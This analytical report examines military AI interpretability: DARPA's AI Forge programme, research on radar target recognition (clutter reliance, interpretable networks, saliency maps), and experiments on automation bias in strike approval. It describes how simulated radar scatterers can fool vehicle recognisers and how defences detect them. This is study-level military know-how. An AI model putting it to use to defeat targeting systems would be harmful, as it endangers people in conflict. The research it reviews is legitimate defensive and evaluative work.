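Outside government, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* also calls for federal investment and for research agreements between interpretability experts and government laboratories. It recommends that agencies favour interpretable AI when they buy software. This preference could have more influence than grants because it would give vendors a commercial reason to make their models easier to understand.

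The White House moves quickly from explanation to prediction, but either is possible without the other. An engineer may work out why a model mistook a tractor for a tank and still not know what the model will do next. Testing can also make an opaque model fairly predictable. If a detector makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, a tester can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, without knowing how it works.

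However, that figure holds only for conditions like those in the trials, and wars often involve new terrain, new sensors or enemies who have started to use decoys. The early Maven detectors, for example, had trouble with new terrain. The best case for military interpretability is that it can help engineers predict how a detector will perform in untested conditions. If they know that it responds to the shape of a gun barrel and not to tracks in the sand, they have some reason to expect it to work on rock, even before anyone has collected test images there.

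### AI Forge

On 1 June 2026, DARPA launched AI Forge, the programme that the plan had recommended. DARPA developed it jointly with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at US universities, and in close collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates commercial models. By late November CAISI had been renamed, as the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows.

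The research agenda came out of a January 2026 workshop attended by eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 Pentagon and intelligence agencies. DARPA says they reached a consensus, which it published as 15 research challenges in *AI Forge*, the programme's guide for universities. The guide does not name the companies. The challenges fall under the Action Plan's three headings: interpretability, control (keeping a system within the limits its operators intend) and adversarial robustness (keeping it working under deliberate attack).

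Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, explained in an August talk why DARPA thinks public money is necessary. According to his slides, *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), companies build AI for speed and usefulness, whereas national security requires "verifiable trust under fire", and the market will not close the gap by itself. The claim about the market is too strong for interpretability in general, since Anthropic and other companies already pay for such research. It is more convincing for needs that few commercial customers share. DARPA's guide mentions strict certification standards, old military computer systems and actions that happen too fast for ordinary human oversight.

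DARPA says it wants "operational interpretability". It defines interpretability as making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to people, and operational interpretability has to do this outside "routine settings". The methods have to work on very large models and produce explanations that people can check are true. The explanations also have to suit their users, since an engineer looking for a fault and an officer deciding whether to act on an alert have different questions. DARPA wants researchers to measure success on benchmarks that resemble military missions, which would be a higher standard than producing plausible explanations.

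The first of the five interpretability challenges is about causes. DARPA notes that many current methods show only that a feature mattered, while a military needs to know which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision and how they will behave under stress. To test whether clutter causes a tank detector's output, an engineer could alter the clutter, or switch off the part of the network that responds to it, and see whether the detector still reports a tank. DARPA hopes operators will eventually be able to use such tests to predict a model's behaviour. It adds that the same tools might extract new scientific ideas from models trained on scientific data.

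In the next challenge, DARPA wants investigators to be able to trace a failure to the original error from records of what the system did, without examining the model's internals. Some failures appear only after a long series of steps, and the original error may be a small misreading much earlier. A military that rents a closed model could use such methods without the vendor's help.

DARPA also wants to automate explanation, because experts cannot examine every model by hand. The automated system would have to handle text, images, sound and other sensor data, and tailor its explanations to different users. The guide warns of "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a model too much, so it calls for continuous checks on the explanations.

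A fourth challenge is about AI agents, which set goals, plan, use tools and update their memory in a loop. An investigator must explain a whole sequence of actions, and DARPA suggests that researchers look for behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures. Military users already have a practical interest in explaining what agents do, because there are plans for an agent-based tool that would offer commanders new target options within seconds. The last challenge, how to judge AI systems that surpass human experts in science, has little to do with interpretability in the usual sense.

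DARPA lists steering, which means changing a model's activations, under the heading of control. It is one possible way to correct a running agent when stopping a fast-moving mission is impractical. DARPA also suggests research on models that can detect when a task is beyond their abilities and request human guidance. Both proposals are meant to keep a model acting as its operators intend, whatever those intentions are.

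By late November DARPA and its partners had revised the agenda for a second round. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, on the programme's contractor-run website, lists four headings, of which "AI assurance" is new. Interpretability has gone from five challenges to two, which are to predict failures as they emerge and to establish what caused them. The question about scientific AI has moved to assurance. Neither interpretability challenge's title mentions explanations for different kinds of user, which had their own challenge in the first round. Judging by the titles, DARPA now wants interpretability mainly to warn of failures and to help investigate accidents.

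### Who can take part, and on what terms

The programme is open to US universities, including military academies, but not to national laboratories or other federally funded research centres. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first enquiry. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 129 participating institutions, including MIT, Harvard, Berkeley and West Point. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* promoted the programme on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers read.

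Each university may submit one proposal per round. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles the submissions, and a governing council picks the teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. In June, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more for each project. The first round had a cap of $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads but not computing, which would pay for a small team for the 12 months a project lasts. Access to computing power and advanced models may be worth more to many academics than the money, since few universities can afford either on the scale of a leading AI company.

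GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including DARPA, NSF, CAISI, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command, the Pentagon's AI office and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Several of these organisations find targets or collect intelligence as part of their work. Their sponsorship shows that they expect to benefit, but not how they intend to use the research. The list doesn't distinguish an agency that wants to protect its models from sabotage from one that wants better targeting.

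According to Marge's slides, universities would get model credits, computing power, operationally relevant data and real military problems to work on. In return, the other participants would get intellectual property, early software, prototypes and potential hires. DARPA also tells companies that they can use AI Forge to "expand national security credibility", so a company might join partly to win government customers.

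In June DARPA expected to require all key research staff to be US citizens or permanent residents. Under the rules that GovSignals later published, this requirement applies only to the principal investigator and any co-investigators, and a foreign researcher on an H-1B work visa may still serve as a technical lead. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a written justification, a form and two identity documents, and get approval before joining the pitch. The field depends heavily on foreign students and postdocs, and some of the best may decide not to take part because of these requirements.

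The results, by contrast, should be available to almost anyone. DARPA told universities not to respond if they would not share their intellectual property, and it encourages them to release their work under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. The work must also qualify as fundamental research, which scientists can normally publish. A Chinese laboratory could use software released this way, as could a safety researcher who would never take Pentagon money.

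The Pentagon is therefore paying to have good researchers work on its problems sooner than they otherwise would, rather than for exclusive access to a technique. Its advantage over other users would come from its data, its classified networks and the staff who know how to apply the results. Paying to speed up the work weakens a common defence researchers give for taking military funding, that the work would have happened anyway. DARPA argues that it would not have happened, or not soon, because the problems lack an immediate commercial payoff. If so, AI Forge should make some difference, but if companies or safety groups would have solved the same problems without DARPA, the programme adds little and so has little value.

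There are no results yet to settle this. The first round had closed by 27 August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, but the site showed no active projects then. No award had become public by 25 November.

### How evidence about a model can widen its use

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the programme's launch statement, gives the hypothesis that research in the three areas can "accelerate the adoption" of AI by industry and federal agencies. Some of that acceleration could come through certification, without any improvement in the models. Once researchers give an official a credible account of how a system behaves, she may approve it for many more units, even though it makes as many mistakes per hundred detections as before.

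DARPA's intended audiences include certification officials. It writes in the guide that robustness tests should give these officials "traceable, auditable, and defensible confidence", and it counts interpretability as part of the wider evidence for putting a system into service. The word "defensible" suggests another attraction, which is that an official who approves a system on the strength of a technical review can point to that review if something goes wrong.

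A review can also show that a system is unfit. DARPA says it wants decision-makers to have "justified confidence", and a review that could never end in rejection would not justify confidence.

Whether an interpretability review expands or restrains military use of AI depends on what officials would have done without it. Suppose ten systems come up for approval, six sound and four unsound, and the review passes five of the sound ones and one of the unsound ones. If officials would otherwise have refused all ten, the review puts six systems into service, including the unsound one. If they would otherwise have approved all ten, the same review keeps four out of service, three of them unsound.

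Maven's history suggests that the Pentagon is closer to the second case for software that advises people. The Pentagon sent Maven's detectors to war zones while they were still often wrong in new terrain, and Central Command used Claude in the war with Iran although nobody, including its developer, can fully explain how such a model works. A lack of interpretability held these systems back little, if at all, so better explanations would probably speed up adoption less than DARPA hopes. They might be more useful as grounds for rejecting or repairing a system.

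This evidence is skewed toward approvals, however, because refusals are harder to see. A system that an official quietly turned down in 2019 would not have appeared in the news. The balance between approval and refusal may also be different for autonomous weapons, which have to pass a senior review under Directive 3000.09. The default there is closer to refusal, and a persuasive account of how a weapon selects its targets could determine whether a prototype is deployed.

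Bad interpretability research is most dangerous when a cautious military uses it. If the review relied on the fluent but unfaithful explanations that DARPA warns about, it might pass three of the four unsound systems instead of one. Officials who would otherwise have refused every system would then put three unsound ones into service and trust them too much. Those who would have approved everything would still be slightly better off, since they would reject one unsound system.

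Incentives could also push reviewers towards approval. The agencies that sponsor AI Forge want to use AI, the companies want to sell it, and DARPA's guide describes success as new techniques, shared standards and a lasting partnership between them. The guide sets no goal for the number of unsafe systems that the research should keep out of service. The second round's emphasis on predicting failures is more encouraging, because such predictions give a commander reasons to switch a system off. It is hard to know in advance whether commanders would act on them. A public count of the systems that the Pentagon rejected, repaired or withdrew because of interpretability evidence would help answer this, and even a classified count would help the officials who decide what to fund.

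## Does explaining a vision model make it better at recognising targets?

Interpretability could also help a military before anyone has to approve a system. If engineers can find out why a recogniser makes mistakes, they may be able to fix it. Most of the public evidence on this comes from radar, because researchers in many countries test their software on the same set of images, called MSTAR. It dates from the 1990s and shows ten types of vehicle, including tanks, troop carriers and a bulldozer. Deep networks now score about 99% on its standard test.

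That score would mean much less if the networks were recognising the ground instead of the vehicles. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the networks relied on the ground. They work at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to China's military.

### Dividing the credit for a correct answer

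An MSTAR image has three regions. The vehicle, or target, is in the middle. Behind it is a dark shadow where the vehicle blocks the radar beam, and around both is clutter, which in MSTAR is flat grassland. Li and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the credit for a correct answer among the three regions. The credit is the score that the network gives to the right vehicle type. For a region *i*, the Shapley value is

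φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The number of regions is n, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out region *i*, including the empty group. The group contains |S| regions, and v(S) is the network's score when only those regions are visible. Li and colleagues hid the others by overwriting them with random noise. The first bracket is a weight, and the second is the amount that region *i* adds to the group's score. The weights make the result an average over every order in which the regions could be revealed.

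Suppose a network gives these scores to the correct vehicle type (the numbers are invented):

| Regions shown | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Target | 4 |
| Clutter | 3 |
| Shadow | 1 |
| Target and clutter | 9 |
| Target and shadow | 5 |
| Clutter and shadow | 4 |
| All three | 10 |

With three regions, the weight is 1/3 when the group is empty, 1/6 when it has one region and 1/3 when it has two. The Shapley values are then:

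Target: 1/3 × (4 − 0) + 1/6 × (9 − 3) + 1/6 × (5 − 1) + 1/3 × (10 − 4) = 5

Clutter: 1/3 × (3 − 0) + 1/6 × (9 − 4) + 1/6 × (4 − 1) + 1/3 × (10 − 5) = 4

Shadow: 1/3 × (1 − 0) + 1/6 × (5 − 4) + 1/6 × (4 − 3) + 1/3 × (10 − 9) = 1

The values add up to 10, the score for the whole image, so the target gets 50% of the credit, the clutter 40% and the shadow 10%. The target and clutter together score 9, which is 2 more than the sum of their separate scores, 4 and 3. A gap like this suggests that the network has learned which vehicle goes with which background.

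Li and colleagues did the same calculation for eight real networks. Four of them are shown here, in order of size:

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy | Clutter | Target | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 million | 95.70% | 35.91% | 44.52% | 19.57% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 million | 97.17% | 27.08% | 53.23% | 19.69% |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 million | 98.00% | 37.80% | 36.46% | 25.74% |
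| ConvNeXtTiny | 27.8 million | 98.19% | 49.69% | 27.35% | 22.96% |

ConvNeXtTiny was the most accurate of the eight networks and also relied most on clutter, which received almost twice as much credit as the target vehicle. Clutter received more credit than the target in the four largest networks. In seven of the eight, the two regions that interacted most strongly were the target and the clutter.

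A region can also have a negative value, meaning the network does better without it. Covering the vehicle with noise helped A-ConvNet, on average, to identify the four vehicle types that stood out least from their background.

### Why the network could fail on new ground

In MSTAR, the grass under a vehicle reveals the vehicle's type, which it should not, perhaps because the height, density or wetness of the grass differed between vehicle types when the images were made. The test images show similar ground and were taken at a downward angle only 2° different from that of the training images, so the clue works in both sets. If a tank is on gravel instead, the clue disappears or points to some other vehicle.

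Li and colleagues checked one such clue, the brightness of the vehicle relative to its background. Radar engineers express this ratio in decibels:

SCR = 20 log₁₀ (average brightness of target / average brightness of clutter)

In the original images, the ratio varies by vehicle type, and the pattern is much the same in the training and test sets. Li and colleagues removed this pattern by giving every image a random ratio between 11 and 14 decibels. To lower an image's ratio from 17 to 11, for example, they multiplied the brightness of its clutter by 10^(6/20), or about 2. Clutter's share of the credit then fell, which confirmed that brightness was one of the clues. The largest networks still relied heavily on clutter. Li and colleagues think this is because rescaling the brightness leaves the texture of the ground intact, and a large network can memorise texture.

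This diagnoses the problem well, but it doesn't show that the networks would recognise targets better in the field. Li and colleagues did not report the networks' accuracy after the change, and they had no images from other terrain. A repaired network might score lower on MSTAR's own test, because it would no longer use a clue that works there.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a later study, tested networks on terrain they had not been trained on. It used ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Shaya trained a network on images from sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on images from a factory, a city and woodland. He repeated this with the vehicle blacked out and with the background blacked out.

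| What the network saw | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and its immediate surroundings | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new scenes, removing the background raised accuracy by 8 points, so the background had been misleading the network. This is the clearest evidence in the public radar literature that acting on the clutter diagnosis improves recognition. Even with the background removed, the network scored 64 points lower in new scenes than in familiar ones. Some of that loss may come from ground left in the picture. The visible square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle fitted in a 45-pixel box, so about two-thirds of the square was not vehicle.

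Whether interpretability deserves credit for the 8 points is debatable. Shaya found the problem by blacking out pixels and retraining the network, which takes two extra training runs. He also notes that radar researchers warned about MSTAR's clutter in 2004 and 2005, long before anyone applied Shapley values to the dataset.

Blacking out pixels is closely related to the Shapley method, which also hides parts of an image and tracks the score. Shaya's retrained networks show how much information the background contains. On MSTAR, a network given only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide still identified the vehicle 73.3% of the time. Shapley values instead show how much of that information a particular trained network uses, which would help an engineer choose between two trained networks. Simple masking is enough to show that clutter is a problem, so the counterfactual uplift from Shapley values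 is small here.

### Attempts to repair the fault

In *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Fein-Ashley, Kannan and Prasanna (2024) cite the Chinese study as evidence that networks learn from the background. One of the three works for the US Army's research organisation. The researchers added attention modules to ResNet-18, a standard network. These modules are small extra layers that learn which parts of an image to emphasise.

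Accuracy on MSTAR rose by between 0.04 and 0.40 percentage points, depending on the module. The larger gain is only about ten more correct answers in 2,425 test images. When the researchers added slight noise to the images, the best module raised accuracy by 1.3 points, so it may make the network somewhat more robust to noise. But all the test vehicles stood on grass familiar from training, where ignoring the background clutter does little to improve accuracy.

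Other researchers have designed networks to separate the vehicle from its surroundings. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) describes one that learns to do this without hand-drawn outlines of the vehicles. That would make it practical for large collections of images, where outlining every vehicle would take too long.

### Recognisers designed to be interpretable

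Engineers can build a network whose reasoning a person can follow, instead of explaining a finished one. Two radar recognisers suggest that this can be done with almost no loss of accuracy, at least on MSTAR. According to *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* (Taskin, Aptoula and Ertürk, 2023), however, the accepted view in the field is that making a network easier to follow makes it less accurate, and DARPA planned its XAI programme around the same trade-off.

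*An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) draws on the physics of radar, in which most of the echo from a vehicle or ship comes from simple shapes, such as a corner where two plates meet, a cylinder or an edge. The method breaks the network's internal features into components that correspond to groups of these shapes, usually six. A single layer then weights the components to identify the target. The paper compares this to recognising an apple by adding 0.35 × red, 0.40 × round and 0.25 × small.

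Wang and colleagues report that, with only ten training images of each vehicle type, their method scored 92.25% on MSTAR, against 88.16% for the best of the other methods they list. With 220 images of each type it scored 99.96%, which an earlier method had already matched using all the training data. The difference was much greater on a set of satellite radar images of six kinds of ship, where their method scored 85.14%, the best other specialised method scored 56.66%, and ordinary networks scored between 44% and 55%.

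The method did much worse than its average on some types of ship. In the same test, it recognised none of the 165 general cargo ships and only 31% of the fishing vessels. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from interpretability. During training, the method learns to group images of the same type and separate different types, which can raise accuracy whether or not anyone can read the components. Wang and colleagues tried different numbers of components and different underlying networks, but did not compare their method with an otherwise identical one without readable components.

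*EMWaveNet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced a neural network's usual layers with a simulation of a radar wave travelling through space. Each layer adjusts the wave's strength and phase (its position in its cycle), and training teaches the layers to concentrate the wave's energy in one of ten areas, one for each vehicle type. Every number in the network therefore has a physical meaning. EMWaveNet scored 99.58% on MSTAR. Ordinary networks scored between 98.19% and 99.82% on the same test, and the smallest had about nine times as many parameters as EMWaveNet.

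EMWaveNet's advantage appeared when its developers made the task harder by adding radar echoes from a forest to the test images, to simulate vehicles hidden under trees. With faint echoes, EMWaveNet and the best rival were almost level. When the forest signal was as strong as the original image's, EMWaveNet was right 66.56% of the time and the best rival 43.22%. When the developers overlaid images of two vehicles, EMWaveNet identified both every time, while the best rival did so 31% of the time.

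These results may not hold in war. The developers added the forest to the images by computer, and they took their training and test images from the same MSTAR collection at the same viewing angle. Shaya warns that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so the test images may be almost the same as those used in training. A separate test with aircraft hidden by hangars had only 12 images, of which EMWaveNet got 10 right and the best competing model got 5.

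The developers attribute the robustness partly to the way radar waves combine. Overlapping waves add together, and a network that imitates this can separate them again. If they are right, building in the physics made the network both better at recognition and easier to understand, so a military that cared only about accuracy would still have wanted it.

### Saliency maps and disguised vehicles

An enemy can try to fool a recogniser by fixing a few small reflectors, called scatterers, to a vehicle so that its radar echo resembles that of something else. In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024), three simulated scatterers cut one network's accuracy on the MSTAR dataset from 97.3% to 8.0%. The US Army Research Laboratory funded the study, and two of the laboratory's staff were co-authors.

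Ye and colleagues built a defence in two parts. One part detects attacks using a network whose weights are ranges of likely values instead of fixed numbers. The network classifies each image many times, drawing slightly different weights each time. If the classifications vary more than usual, the system raises an alarm. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 20% of normal images, it caught 81% to 92% of the altered ones.

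The other part is a saliency map that shows an analyst where the scatterers may be. Ye and colleagues computed it with guided backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to find which pixels raised the score. They averaged the maps from the repeated runs, gave less weight to pixels on which the runs disagreed, and kept only the highest-scoring pixels. Maps of 50 pixels, less than 1% of the image, covered between 54.9% of the scatterers (when there were three) and 90.7% (when there was one). With ten pixels, coverage fell to between 23.5% and 73.6%.

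This is better evidence than most saliency studies offer, because Ye and colleagues knew exactly where the scatterers were and could check the map against them. But the method detects the attack from disagreement between runs, not from the map. The measure also counts only the scatterers that the map covers, not the unrelated pixels it highlights. Scatterers reflect strongly, so a map that marked unusual bright spots might find many of them too. Ye and colleagues did not test such a map, so it is unknown how much looking inside the network adds. They also did not test whether analysts make better decisions with the maps.

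The broader objection is that saliency maps can mislead. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, point out that the same pixels can matter to several possible answers. If a network gives similar scores to two models of tank and its map is brightest over the turret, the map may not explain why the network chose one over the other. Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026), in *Aperture*, write that Grad-CAM, one of the most popular ways to make such maps, is not guaranteed to show accurately how the model decides.

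One check is to replace a network's trained weights with random ones and draw the map again. If the new map looks much the same, the original cannot be showing what the network learned. Ye and colleagues do not report trying this.

Engineers can also read too much into a map that looks right. Fein-Ashley and colleagues claim that attention modules make a network easier to explain. They support this with Grad-CAM maps of four sample images, in which the networks with attention focus more on the vehicle. That focus is desirable, but accuracy hardly changed, and four images cannot show that the network would work on different terrain. An engineer who relied on the maps might deploy the detector in a new region and only then discover that it works poorly. Shaya's test, which measures accuracy in new scenes with and without the background, would be a much safer basis for deciding whether to deploy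 it.

### Concepts and sparse autoencoders in overhead images

Bénard and two of the three co-authors work for Thales, a French defence and electronics company. The team favours a different approach called a concept bottleneck. The network first scores an image on concepts a person can name, such as "beak" and "legs" for a bird, then uses only those scores to classify the object. Earlier versions often used too many concepts for a person to follow. One needed about 50 for each class in a simple test with ten classes.

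Bénard and colleagues' method picks a handful of concepts and combines them more flexibly than simpler concept bottlenecks do. It beat those interpretable models at object detection in xView, a public set of overhead images, but this doesn't show that it would beat a good opaque model.

Mondal and colleagues used concepts, meaning visible features such as chimneys, to identify six kinds of industrial site in satellite images from the United States, India and China. Each image covers about 4 square kilometres, and a chimney that distinguishes one kind of plant from another may fill less than 0.4% of it. Their system, Aperture, uses a general-purpose AI model to check for each feature, zooming in to the scale at which the feature should be visible. It beat other methods that need no training by more than 10 points on F1, a measure that penalises both missed sites and false alarms.

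The researchers intended the system for environmental monitoring, but a military analyst could use it to look for power plants. Much of the gain seems to come from the zooming and the more capable AI model. But the concepts are useful in practice because an expert can rewrite the description when a type of plant changes its appearance, without retraining anything.

Researchers have only recently applied sparse autoencoders to overhead imagery. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) applied them to two models that summarise satellite data for every 10-metre square of land as a set of numbers. They wanted features that each stood for one thing, such as cropland or water. On one of the models, 88% of the features matched at most one of 20 groups of concepts, whereas a typical number in the original summary was linked to 12. However, most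 of the features matched none of the groups.

Benson and colleagues then repeated the work with an autoencoder that had learned only how to use a random dictionary of features. Each of its features matched just as few concepts. A feature can therefore look specific even if the autoencoder hasn't learned a meaningful dictionary. The autoencoders with learned dictionaries did, however, reconstruct the original data much more accurately.

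Benson and colleagues also tried two practical uses, finding subtypes within broad kinds of land cover and detecting places unlike those on which a model had trained. A military would want the second because it could warn that a detector was being used on unfamiliar terrain. The researchers concluded that neither was reliable enough for practical use yet.

The closest work to target recognition uses ordinary photographs. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) took a network that sorted aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy and broke its activations into 8,192 features. Some features matched recognisable parts, such as cockpits, windows and landing gear, while others mixed several things. One responded mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines, but only on Boeing 737s. Sharma did not change the network, so the work could not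 have made it more accurate. An engineer could use such features to check whether a network recognises an aircraft by its shape or by its paint.

### Compared with more data, better sensors and larger models

The largest improvement in the MSTAR study by Li, Yang and colleagues, reported in a footnote, came from pretraining on ordinary photographs rather than from explaining the model. ConvNeXtTiny scored 55% when trained on radar images alone and 98% when trained on photographs first. Pretraining also made the model rely less on clutter, although clutter still received half of the attribution.

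Training on more radar images also improves accuracy. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a conventional deep network scored 77.86% on MSTAR with 20 training images of each vehicle type and 93.04% with 80. The choice of images matters as well. Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and varied the radar's downward viewing angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away from the test angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Adding more angles without adding images did not help.

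Larger or more specialised models are less dependable. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a model already trained on about 180,000 radar images. In familiar conditions it was about as accurate as his usual network, but it relied more on the background. In new scenes it did no better than the usual network, scoring 16.8%, and cropping out the background raised this to 26.1%. The comparison between the two networks is less certain, because the dataset's official benchmark ranks them the other way round.

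None of these studies measures how much a better sensor would add. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists the ability to work with different sensors, frequencies and resolutions among the field's goals, which suggests that switching sensors can create new problems. A sharper radar would probably make vehicles easier to tell apart, but engineers might need to collect new training images to benefit from it.

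In published results, additional data has improved recognition far more than explanation has. Explanation can still help engineers decide what data to collect. An engineer who knows that a network relies on grass to recognise tanks can photograph tanks on gravel, and may avoid spending a year collecting more pictures of tanks on grass. That could be valuable to a military, because radar images of foreign vehicles are expensive and sometimes impossible to get. But a simple masking test would usually lead to the same decision.

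Some dangerous errors can be prevented without explaining the model. Shaya trained a network on pictures of most vehicle types at the test angle, but included a few types only at an angle 45° away. The network recognised those few types in 9% of their test images, and in nearly all the others it mistook them for types it had been trained on at the test angle. An error like this could lead a targeting system to classify a farm vehicle as a military one. Shaya suggests sending the image to an analyst whenever the nearest reference picture comes from a very different angle. The system already records the angle, so nobody has to look inside the network to apply this rule.

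### Where the techniques came from

Little of this work originated in AI safety. Shapley values come from game theory in the 1950s. Computer-vision researchers developed guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and attention modules for images in general, and machine-learning researchers introduced concept bottlenecks in 2020. The simple shapes that Wang and colleagues use come from radar engineering, where researchers were applying them to target recognition by 1997. Radar specialists working on battlefield target recognition raised the warnings about MSTAR's clutter.

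Sparse autoencoders have the strongest connection to safety research, but part of their history lies outside it. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traces one kind to work on images in 2013. Researchers later used them to interpret language models, and the 2025 paper applies that work to vision. Much of the language-model research came from AI companies that hoped to make their models safer. Benson and colleagues and Sharma both build on that research, so safety research has clearly influenced the study of satellite images and aircraft, but it has not yet produced a measured improvement in recognising either.

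Explanation is still a small part of research on satellite and aerial images. *Opening the Black-Box*, a review by Höhl, Obadic and colleagues (2024), reports about 70 papers on machine learning for every one on explainable AI. The count includes civilian as well as military research, and the number of papers is a poor guide to their value. Still, it suggests that if safety researchers stopped publishing, most people trying to improve target recognition would hardly have to change their plans.

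## Do explanations help the people who approve strikes?

Some developers propose showing the officer who approves a strike the reasons for each recommendation. An engineer can spend weeks finding out why a faulty recogniser confuses tractors with tanks, but the officer has far less time, cannot retrain anything, and must decide about a specific object that day. The best evidence on whether explanations help comes from experiments that record what people decide with and without them.

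### Accuracy, speed and trust in a wrong answer

People who work with a machine can go wrong in two directions. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its advice even when the advice is probably better than one's own judgement. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification helped cause two accidents that killed three people, according to Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

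A test of an explanation should therefore measure how accurate the final decision is, how long it takes, and what the person does when the machine is wrong. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of drone operators, uses two rates to measure how people respond to the machine's answers. The first is how often people who were initially wrong switch to the machine's correct answer. The second is how often people who were initially right keep their answer when the machine wrongly disagrees. If an explanation raises the first rate and lowers the second, people trust the machine more but are no better at telling when it is right.

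The accuracy of the joint decision is

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

where p is how often the machine is right, a is the share of its right answers that the officer accepts, and r is the share of its wrong answers that the officer rejects. Suppose a machine labels 100 vehicles as military, and 80 of them are (the numbers are invented):

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
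| Military vehicles approved, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Civilian vehicles rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 80 |
| Recommendations accepted | 80 | 92 |
| Civilian vehicles approved | 8 | 16 |

The officer now accepts 92 recommendations instead of 80, but accuracy falls from 84% to 80%, and twice as many civilian vehicles are on the strike list.

Accuracy can rise while this happens. If 95 of the 100 vehicles were military and the officer accepted and rejected at the same rates as before, the explanation would raise accuracy from 88.5% to about 91%, but the officer would approve four civilian vehicles instead of two. When the machine is very accurate, missing more of its errors barely lowers the officer's overall accuracy.

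Speed matters too, since faster reviews at the same error rate mean more wrong approvals in a shift.

### What the older experiments found

According to Gunning and Aha, the teams in DARPA's Explainable AI programme tested users' understanding, trust and task performance. Only task performance shows whether people decide better. One group of researchers compared four ways of explaining an AI agent's choices and found that none was clearly best. They had more success when they added a procedure for reviewing the agent's actions, modelled on soldiers' after-action reviews. People who followed it were significantly better at finding flaws in the agent's reasoning than people who did not.

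Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies that had found a benefit from explanations, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy, the AI alone with 87.0%, and the two together with 74.6%. An explanation that persuades people to agree with such an AI will look helpful, even though the AI would be more accurate on its own.

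Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school entrance exam. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer.

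On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw highlights for the AI's answer were right 88% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No type of explanation made people significantly more accurate than the confidence score did on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written the explanations.

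On the beer reviews and the exam questions, an explanation of the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were obvious enough for people to learn to rely on it less. The participants could learn quickly because they found out after every answer whether they had been right. Officers who approve strikes rarely get that kind of feedback. The US military took 17 months to confirm that its February 2024 strikes in Iraq had killed a student.

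*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) later reanalyzed the same data and found that, in nearly every case, the explanations of reviews gave people almost no useful information beyond what they already had. This is plausible, since the highlighted words came from a review the person was already reading. A saliency map has a similar limitation, because it highlights pixels in an image already on the analyst's screen.

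Horowitz and Kahn studied automation bias in a military task where the advice came without explanations. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Among people with the least background in AI, the estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20%. It peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people defer to it more than none at all. But the measure is rough, because switching includes both correcting a mistake and abandoning a right answer.

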